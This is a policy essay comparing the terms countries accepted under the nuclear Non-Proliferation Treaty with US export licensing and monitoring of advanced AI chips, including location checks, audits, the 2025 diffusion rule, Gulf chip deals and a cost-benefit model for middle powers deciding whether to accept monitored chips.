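Japan and Brazil both have large nuclear programmes but joined on very different terms. Nigeria represents the many developing members with little nuclear industry. It has a small Chinese-built research reactor, supplied through the IAEA, and no nuclear power stations. Table entries marked "measured" rest on counts or dated records, and those marked "judged" depend on an interpretation of the history.

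| | Japan | Brazil | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to technology | 77 agreements with the United States and France, 1945–2003 (measured). Large gain, owed partly to its American alliance (judged) | 75 agreements with the United States, Germany, Argentina and France, 1945–2003 (measured). Little extra gain from joining in 1998 (judged) | One research reactor (measured). Small gain (judged) |
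| Neighbours' restraint | Mixed: South Korea has no nuclear weapons, North Korea does (measured). Moderate gain (judged) | Argentina has no nuclear weapons (measured). Large gain, mostly from the two countries' own inspection pact (judged) | South Africa gave up its bombs and no other African state has any (measured). Moderate gain (judged) |
| Disruption and secrets | Among the most inspected states for decades (measured). Moderate cost (judged) | Kept its centrifuges covered (measured). Small cost (judged) | One small reactor to inspect (measured). Very small cost (judged) |
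| Dependence on suppliers | American consent needed to reprocess, given in advance since 1988 (measured). Moderate cost (judged) | Enriches uranium itself (measured). Small cost since joining (judged) | Foreign fuel for its reactor (measured). Small cost, as it has no power stations to lose (judged) |
| Unequal status | Some cost, softened by treatment comparable to Euratom's (judged) | High cost, by its governments' own account (judged) | Some cost, with little power to change it (judged) |

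The agreement counts come from Fuhrmann's dissertation, which lists the pairs of countries that signed the most agreements. Brazil's total nearly equals Japan's, although Japan ratified the treaty in 1976 and Brazil did not join until five years before the count ends. The totals count a large reactor sale and a small research exchange equally, so they do not show that the two countries received equal amounts of technology. Still, they make it hard to argue that refusing to join had cut Brazil off from nuclear cooperation.

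Japan probably gained the most in absolute terms. It built one of the world's largest nuclear power industries with foreign technology, and the United States agreed to let it reprocess spent fuel, a concession South Korea is still trying to match. Japan might have received much of this anyway as an American ally. The treaty and the later Protocol added a way to persuade other countries that its plutonium was not for weapons, which Japan especially needed because of its wartime history.

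Whether Brazil gained or lost overall depends on the starting date used. By the time it joined the treaty, it had its own enrichment technology and had settled its rivalry with Argentina. Waiting got it better terms but required years of secret work on centrifuges.

Nigeria gave up much less than either. It had no realistic prospect of a bomb in 1968 and has almost nothing for inspectors to disrupt, so even a little assistance could make joining worthwhile. Nigeria also wanted Africa to be free of nuclear weapons, which happened when South Africa dismantled its arsenal. South Africa's leaders had their own reasons for doing so, including the end of the Cold War and of the fighting in Angola, and it is uncertain how much the treaty contributed.

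## What monitored AI chips would ask of the countries that buy them, 2022–2026

Brazil kept foreign inspectors from seeing its centrifuges, but its companies have needed American licences to import advanced AI chips since 19 November 2026, as have companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The United States began restricting exports of these chips in October 2022 to keep them from China, and a year later extended the restrictions to countries that might pass the chips on to China, including the Gulf states. Officials, legislators and Nvidia, the main seller, have since been working out how to check where exported chips are and who is using them.

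### Why chips are easier to control than software

Companies build AI systems from algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and send abroad, but someone has to manufacture a chip, ship it and plug it in. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from an Oxford research group, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that chips are therefore the easiest of the three to control in a way that other countries can verify.

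Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips on sale, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. A government that can impose conditions on these companies can extend those conditions to buyers almost everywhere. Huawei sells a Chinese alternative, but its chips have so far been less powerful and harder to obtain.

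Training a leading model also takes many chips. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, and some companies now run clusters of hundreds of thousands. Together with their servers, 16,000 H100s draw more than 20 megawatts, so they need a power connection and a cooling system that outsiders can notice.

An inspector could count chips more easily than plutonium. Each chip has a serial number, whereas some plutonium gets stuck in a plant's pipes, which leaves a margin of error that could hide a theft. But an inspector would learn less from the count about what the owner is doing. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, while the same chip can be used to forecast the weather or help write malicious software, and a foreign customer can rent it over the internet while it stays where it is.

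The number of chips may also matter less in future. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will get more out of each chip. If both come true, inspectors who visit only the largest sites will miss more and more.

### What each kind of check reveals

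The table lists the main forms of monitoring, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Form of monitoring | What it reveals | Who learns it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use declaration | The buyer, the site and the stated purpose | The seller and the US Commerce Department | In force for licensed exports |
| On-site audit | How many chips are present, and sometimes who rents them | The auditor, usually an American official or the seller | In use at some sites |
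| Location check | How far a chip can be from a known server | Whoever runs the server, at present Nvidia | In use, so far mostly by choice |
| Remote reporting | How busy the chips are; in some proposals, what they compute | The data centre's owner and the seller | Basic readings in use; reports on computations only proposed |
| Built-in limits or shut-off | Whether the chip is obeying a rule | Whoever holds the keys, who can also stop the chip | Only proposed for exported AI chips |

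A declaration proves little, because a smuggler can set up a front company to sign it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China.

An auditor who reads the serial numbers can confirm that the chips are where the buyer said, but only at the time of the visit. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an American bill provides only for "periodic" audits, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The IAEA normally announces its routine nuclear inspections in advance and relies on seals and cameras between visits, though Rehman contrasts the audits with nuclear inspections that are supposedly random or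 at very short notice. A data centre could have cameras too, but seals would be a nuisance on servers that technicians regularly have to open.

Remote reporting lets the seller monitor chips between audits and reveals more about the buyer's business. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers could install to monitor their own chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it covers more than 100,000 chips and combines server readings with signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. The number covered is a small fraction of the millions Nvidia sells each year.

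Such readings can be commercially sensitive. If thousands of chips run at full load for two months, their owner is probably training a model, which a competitor would like to know. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German guide for companies that rent such chips, describes the data the tool collects and what tenants should agree on with their provider.

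Chips with built-in limits would restrict buyers most, because they could block forbidden tasks or stop working when their licence expired. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises a bill that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, plans to introduce next year. Under the bill, nobody could run an advanced chip without a licence, and the chip would not connect until someone had verified it. A buyer under such a system would be more exposed to a cut-off than a country that imports reactor fuel. A power reactor typically runs for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, which gives its owner time to negotiate, whereas a chip's licence could lapse within days.

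### How a delay becomes a distance

A location check works by timing a message. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds inside and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and have to cover the distance twice, so the chip can be no farther away than:

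maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres. It is usually much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delay. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is inside the circle, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy.

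Suppose the server is in Singapore. Sanya, on China's southern island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply by fibre. Radio signals travel faster, at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, but even a perfect radio link would take more than 13 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds would therefore show that the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

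The same reply could come from Malaysia or much of western Indonesia. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal travelling at 200 kilometres per millisecond covers that distance and back in 0.32 milliseconds. Even at that accuracy, the server might not be able to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one across the strait in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. This matters a good deal if the two countries have different quotas, though little if the only aim is to keep chips out of China.

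Countries bordering China would need servers closer to the chips. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the border, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to confirm that the chip had not crossed into China. The system's operator would have to place trusted servers near every large group of chips.

If smugglers extract a chip's secret key, they can put it in a computer in Singapore and have that computer answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. A chip that never leaves Malaysia will also pass every location check, even if a Chinese company uses it over the internet.

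### The diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a worldwide system of chip licences, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three groups:

| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Germany | No cap on chips for use at home |
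| Second | Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia | A cap on each country, equal to about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027 |
| Third | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes | Washington would normally refuse a licence |

The Commerce Department set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Each country in the second group could import chips totaling 790 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap allowed about 50,000 H100s, or fewer chips of a more powerful model.

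The rule gave countries in the second group several ways to get more chips. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per customer a year, did not count towards the cap. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and security could double its cap. A company that met American security standards could apply for a status that allowed it as many as 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. Cloud companies from the first group could also put up to 7 per cent of their AI computing capacity in any one of these countries. In effect, a country in the second group could have many more chips if it accepted American security standards or if a company from an allied country owned them.

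Poland, an American ally for 25 years, was unhappy to be in the second group, as were others in the European Union. The rule put ten EU members in the first group and seventeen in the second. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia also attacked the rule. These complaints were mostly about the caps and the ranking of countries, and much less about the checks.

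Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the Commerce Department did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026.

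### Chips for the Gulf

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with one country at a time. In the same week of May 2025, President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the Emirates and announced large AI projects in both.

The Emirates plan a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of electricity. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. In return, the Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, to prevent anyone from diverting the chips, and to invest in American data centres at least as large as their own. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested in it in 2024.

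The Saudi buyer is Humain, a state-owned AI company. Nvidia said it would supply several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

Licences came more slowly than announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". For G42, that was about a third of the yearly share Reuters had reported. Countries negotiating safeguards agreements in the 1970s could read the model text, but the department did not publish its conditions in full, so other governments cannot easily tell what the two companies accepted or ask for the same terms.

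Both deals were still in place in December 2026, but buyers in both countries need American licences for further chips. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have probably obtained far more chips than they would have under the diffusion rule's standard cap, but the deals leave them dependent on one administration's goodwill.

In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" exports, packages that combine American chips, data centres, models and software. Buyers can get help with financing, but the order left export controls in place, so exporters still need any licence the chips require.

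### New American rules in late 2026

Some Chinese companies had stopped trying to import chips and were renting them in other countries. The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS 2026) said its new rule was meant to stop them from getting around the restrictions this way. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and companies can comment on it until 19 January.

It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if the seller knows the site will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. An operator has to add together sites it runs as one system, so it cannot stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several buildings. To comply, a cloud company in Europe or Asia has to find out who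 ultimately owns its customers.

The rule also covers data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold. They have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". As with the American nuclear law of 1978, customers are learning some of the conditions after buying the equipment.

Five countries now need licences for all advanced AI chips because American officials think smugglers use those countries. A company headquartered in the United States can still ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports it, but a Malaysian company has to apply for one. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. Malaysia had tried to show that it could police the trade itself by requiring companies,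 from July 2025, to give 30 days' notice and get a permit before sending American AI chips on to another country.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that these companies will have to prove where their chips are, and that a new head of compliance will answer to Huang and the board. Nvidia gave no start date. It had reportedly begun with cloud companies in Southeast Asia, which had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

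Buyers will probably object more to sharing information with the American government than to the price. Faisal notes that the software can track processors for audits by that government, which may therefore receive information about a foreign company's equipment. IAEA inspectors are not allowed to share what they learn with any government, and a country can reject individual inspectors. No treaty gives Nvidia's customers such rights.

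The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would originally have required exported chips to be able to verify their own location. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would instead let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location checks and audits. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose a requirement "to the maximum extent practicable".

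In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that of course they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its 30 November announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe.

In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to agree. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that called his support "a significant endorsement". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who also supports the bills, wants every chip that leaves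 the United States to carry a tag showing which country it goes to. On 9 December the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported, in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай*, that House Republicans had then published a text of the defence bill that would tighten limits on chip sales to China. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, so the Act was not law.

### China's questions to Nvidia

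China objected to monitored chips before any law required them. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export limits. It told the company to submit evidence. The regulator pointed out that American legislators wanted tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

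Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote publicly that they also had no kill switches and should never have any, because hackers could use them too. The regulator has not published proof of a hidden control in the H20.

The suspicion had some basis, though. In August Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes in the servers, not in the chips. But a buyer who finds one will be less willing to take the seller's word about the chips, which are far harder to examine.

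Chinese officials also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare was a convenient way to persuade them. That summer they discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September, according to the Financial Times, they told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia model made for China. It is hard to say how much of this was due to fear of surveillance and how much to industrial policy. Most other countries that import AI chips have no domestic supplier comparable to Huawei.

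### Proposals for international inspection

Under all these schemes, the United States or an American company checks the buyers, with no checks on the United States itself. Several research groups have proposed systems in which countries would check one another, which is closer to what Sweden and India asked for in 1967.

Harack and colleagues conclude that countries could already verify an agreement to share chips, provided that the supplier can tolerate the risk of misuse. Countries cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. The difficulty is showing that a computation followed the rules without revealing the model or the data.

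The proposed solution has two parts. Technicians would install special equipment in data centres to support claims about what the chips have done. Governments would also build a shared data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted, and run computations there to check those claims without revealing the underlying secrets. The second part works a little like the settlement at Brazil's enrichment plant, where inspectors checked the pipes without seeing the machines.

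A state without a frontier AI developer could gain from several of the agreements Harack and colleagues discuss. A leading country might share the economic benefits of AI with it, or provide chips or access to AI systems, and verification would let the recipient show it was not misusing them. Countries could also pool resources in a joint project, which Harack and colleagues consider easy to verify even now. They compare this with the European Coal and Steel Community, in which former enemies put two industries important to war under common management. They do not settle whether a country with the best AI would want to share it.

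The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI, has drafted treaties with much stricter terms. Its November 2025 draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 needed in 2022. Members would move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities.

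The drafters chose so small a number because 16 H100s would need roughly five years to reach the banned level. An H100 at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ and would take 10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds. But 16 H100s cost perhaps half a million dollars, which many universities and medium-sized companies can afford. Monitoring would therefore cover many organisations in countries that have never trained a large model. Those countries would mainly gain protection from a danger that others are creating, and they could keep using existing AI systems.

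Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a study for the British research agency ARIA, propose building the rules into the hardware. An extra processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It could report on what the chip had done or stop it from breaking an agreed rule, so a government could prove its compliance without admitting inspectors to the data centre. Engineers already use security chips with some of these functions, but the complete device is still a proposal. An international body would set the standard, oversee production, and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres.

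Aarne and Petrie take the fear of hidden controls seriously, citing long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They warn that similar flaws in a chip's physical defences might be even harder to find. Rival countries could design the hardware together and justify each choice. Alternatively, a device could contain two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs, and lock if their outputs differ. Using two processors might raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

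They also consider who could change the rules after a country had bought the chips. One possibility is to require several approvers to consent to each update, with a basic set of rules that would apply if they disagreed. This could protect importing countries in a way that no current American scheme does, but only if some of those countries were among the approvers or the basic rules guaranteed that their chips would keep working.

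With two processors, a country outside both blocs would not have to trust either bloc, but Aarne and Petrie note that it would have to trust the two not to collude. Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

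## Whether a middle power would rationally accept monitored AI chips

A government that wants advanced AI chips has to decide whether to take them on the seller's terms. If it considers only its own country's interests and can put a rough value on each consequence, it should accept monitored chips when

qV + S − C − K > B

| Term | Meaning | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of access to the chips, including later replacements | Reactors, fuel and training |
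| q | Chance that supply continues, from 0 to 1 | Whether a fuel contract survives a change in the seller's laws |
| S | Security gained because other countries accept monitoring too | A neighbour's renunciation of nuclear weapons |
| C | Cost of the monitoring, including the secrets it exposes | Interrupted production and visiting inspectors |
| K | Expected loss if the supplier disables or exploits chips already installed | Almost none |
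| B | Value of the best alternative | Home-made centrifuges, or a less demanding seller |

K is the probability of abuse multiplied by the damage, so a 5 per cent chance of a loss worth 300 gives K = 15. The loss could easily exceed the value of the chips if hospitals and banks depended on them. K has almost no nuclear counterpart because suppliers could not switch off a reactor from abroad.

S is easy to overstate, because a country should count only the security it would lose by refusing. If its neighbours would accept monitoring anyway, it gets that security even if it refuses, and S is close to zero. S is larger if one refusal would lead to others, as India's refusal to sign the NPT led to Pakistan's.

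Suppose, purely for illustration, that V = 100, q = 0.9, S = 5, C = 8, K = 15 and B = 60. Accepting is worth 90 + 5 − 8 − 15 = 72, which is more than 60, so the country should accept. If q falls to 0.7, accepting is worth only 52 and the country should refuse. The break-even point is

q = (B − S + C + K) ÷ V = (60 − 5 + 8 + 15) ÷ 100 = 0.78

With these numbers, every extra point of C, K or B raises the break-even by one percentage point. Small yearly risks also add up, and any five-year period includes at least one American presidential election. If supply has a 95 per cent chance of continuing each year, its chance of lasting five years is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, which is just below the break-even.

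### When monitoring gives away too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argued that the superpowers colluded to enforce the NPT, also explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) how inspection can become so risky that no deal is possible. They consider two rival states. One might secretly arm, and the other might respond with an attack, sanctions or more weapons of its own. Both would save money if the first agreed not to arm, but the second would need a way to check that it was complying.

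Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. The probability of detecting a violation must therefore be above a minimum set by the temptation to cheat and below a maximum set by what else the inspectors learn. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors could learn only whether the state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation.

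Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the security office that guarded him and had hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

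The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the same problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept this themselves. They later proposed putting a sensor at a missile factory to detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

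How much a check on AI chips reveals depends on the promise it verifies. If a buyer has promised only to keep its chips out of China, a location check is nearly enough and exposes little. If it has promised not to train certain models, someone has to learn what the chips are computing, and the same machines may hold a bank's customer records or an army's plans. Military and civilian uses of AI chips look alike, and the chips are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when a technology has both of these features.

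Even the chips' locations can be sensitive. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* notes that the war between the United States and Iran included the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. An attacker can find the biggest data centres without an inspector's list, so location checks add the most risk at smaller or military sites.

Coe and Vaynman's theory concerns rivals, and most countries that buy American chips are not rivals of the United States. The United States is unlikely to use information from Nvidia to attack a Japanese data centre. But it could use the information in a trade dispute, and American cloud companies would benefit from knowing how busy their foreign competitors are. A friendly country's main losses would probably be commercial, and these are smaller than the military losses a rival would risk, so a deal should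 be easier to reach.

### What else a buyer could use

A country that refuses monitored chips can look for Chinese ones, rent computing power abroad, or run models that anyone can download. None of these options fully replaces a large supply of Nvidia's best chips, and they put quite different things at risk.

Huawei's chips are hard to get in quantity. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the American export control bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. In May, the Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break American export rules. A Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project built on Ascend chips that same month, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. Chinese chips would also leave the buyer dependent on a foreign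 government, and China has its own reasons to want information about other countries' data centres.

Renting is quick and needs little investment, but there are few places to rent from. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90 per cent, and finds that the top fifty foundation models all come from those two countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey of public cloud services that found sites offering AI chips in only 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 of these sites, and the rest of the world had 52.

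A customer that rents also gives up more control than one that buys monitored chips. The provider owns the machines, knows who is using them and can end the service immediately. The advantage of renting is that a customer that is cut off loses a subscription but isn't left with a building full of useless equipment.

Open-weight models are the most useful alternative for countries with modest needs. Their developers publish the trained model as a file, so a government can run it on its own servers and nobody can take it back. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers them one of the main ways for countries without large data centres to gain some independence in AI. Smaller versions run on ordinary servers. By one estimate Gomes cites, the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in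 the two years to October 2024.

But a country that downloads a model still can't train the next one, and developers may stop publishing their best work. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview published by Tom Reed, the policy researcher Leicht estimates that downloadable models are about four months behind the frontier and expects the gap to grow. A tax office can wait four months for a better model, but a country defending its power grid may not be able to. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that a state could lose access to the strongest models for defence while attackers keep using nearly equivalent ones.

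B therefore depends on the purpose, and a government doesn't have to make one choice for its whole economy. It could let commercial cloud companies buy monitored chips while its ministries run open models on machines that nobody else controls. Countries could make a similar split under item-specific safeguards until 1992, when the nuclear suppliers ruled it out for new sales. Chip suppliers could try to rule it out too.

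### The Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has already accepted a deal of this kind. It wants to make AI a major industry, it has money and space for data centres, and the Gulf states' advantage is cheap energy, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). Access is therefore very valuable to the UAE, and its alternatives are poor, since no Chinese company could fill a campus planned for five gigawatts. If B in the example were 35 instead of 60 and nothing else changed, the UAE should accept at any q above 0.53.

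They may need that margin, because G42's first licence fell well short of the expected number of chips. Two features of the deal improve the odds a little. American companies were to own four-fifths of the imported chips, so shutting the campus down would hurt them. The Emirates have also promised to invest in American data centres, which gives the United States something to lose if relations break down, although it could also seize those Emirati assets in a dispute.

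The Emirates could still have asked for a chip clause like the one in their 2009 nuclear agreement, which lets them seek new terms if a neighbour gets a better deal. Washington would give up little by agreeing, unless it planned to offer Saudi Arabia better terms.

### Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Some allies make things the chip industry cannot do without. ASML in the Netherlands makes chip-printing machines, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and Japan supplies many chemicals and tools. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that American export controls depend on the cooperation of these countries and Taiwan. The United States would find it hard to cut them off without damaging its own supply, so they can expect a high q and a low K.

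Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* advises countries to build their economic and foreign policy around such bottlenecks. But the leverage is limited, because SK Hynix would lose its best customer if it stopped selling to Nvidia, and ASML's machines contain American parts that Washington could withhold. Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for defence. They can credibly threaten to delay or complicate American plans, but probably not to stop supplying altogether.

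These countries' main concern is likely to be that monitoring could expose company secrets. They have large companies with valuable secrets, as West Germany and Japan did in 1967, and some of those companies compete with Nvidia or its customers. Like the industrial states then, they should agree in principle but withhold final consent until they have settled what inspectors can see. Because they can offer more than their agreement, they could also ask for a guaranteed supply of chips in return.

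If this strategy fails, the remaining option is for a group of allies to build a frontier model themselves. Reed reports that Leicht estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion. That is far more than any of these governments would spend to avoid a location check, but the expense might seem worthwhile if Washington began restricting access to the best models.

### India and Brazil

India and Brazil have less reason to trust American promises. The diffusion rule would have capped their chip imports, though neither is an American adversary. India also has the experience of the Tarapur nuclear power station, which the United States built and promised to fuel. Fuel deliveries stopped after the 1978 American law, and France took over the supply. An Indian official estimating q could reasonably start well below 0.9.

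Unequal status also makes monitoring less attractive to both countries, because they have spent decades objecting to rules that bind buyers and exempt the powers that wrote them. Open-weight models can also meet the ordinary needs of their large populations quite well, such as translation, schooling and public services.

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes India and Brazil as "swing states" that can win concessions from both the United States and China. This fits Brazil better than India. India has a disputed border with China, banned hundreds of Chinese apps after soldiers died on that border in 2020, and would be reluctant to depend on Huawei. India's advantage is its size. American cloud companies are investing heavily there and would lobby against a cut-off.

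Both countries are probably close to break-even, so the type of monitoring matters. They could reasonably accept location checks and audits at commercial data centres. They should refuse chips that a foreign government could switch off, at least for their armed forces and public services. If such a feature raised K in the example from 15 to 25, they would need to be 88 per cent sure of continued supply.

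India has one more reason to hold out, because it refused the NPT and still got access to nuclear trade 40 years later. But waiting does more harm with chips than with reactors, because a country that misses several generations of chips also fails to develop the engineers and companies that grow up around them.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that middle powers avoid both self-sufficiency and complete dependence, and keep enough capacity, choice and portability (the ability to move software and data to another supplier) to bargain. Portability protects India and Brazil at relatively low cost, since it makes their alternatives more valuable and limits the damage if the first supplier turns hostile.

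### How far the nuclear comparison holds

AI chips differ from nuclear technology in ways that pull the decision in both directions.

| Difference | Effect on the terms | Favours acceptance? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips age within years, while a reactor can run for decades | The buyer needs new supplies sooner, but can also leave a bad deal sooner | Partly |
| A supplier could control chips remotely | K rises, though remote checks can replace some visits and so lower C | Mostly no |
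| Chips serve every industry | V rises, but so do C and K | Only if supply is reliable |
| No agreed forbidden use | S falls, and sellers are freer to add conditions later, which lowers q | No |

Chips become obsolete quickly, which strengthens a supplier's leverage. Belfield notes that companies cannot usefully stockpile chips because new generations soon overtake them, so anyone who wants to compete has to keep buying. A country can stockpile reactor fuel and wait out a dispute, but AI chips lose most of their value in a few years. However, a government that buys monitored chips is committed only until it next needs to replace them, whereas the NPT has been permanent since 1995. The government can therefore leave a bad bargain more easily than an NPT member can, provided another seller exists by then.

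The most serious difference from nuclear inspections is that no particular use of the chips is forbidden. Non-nuclear states knew in 1968 what they were giving up, and inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that computations leave no physical traces, so an inspector visiting a data centre could not easily tell what its chips had been used for. Nor can anyone estimate how quickly a country could turn its chips to dangerous purposes, as the IAEA can for enriched uranium. Current American conditions forbid diverting chips to China. That rule is clear enough, but it mainly protects the United States, and Brazil, for example, gains little security from knowing that Malaysia's chips are still in Malaysia.

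*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, along with the main objections to doing so. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that much of it is software that is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than institutions can respond. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Other critics argue that the IAEA has failed too often to serve as a model.

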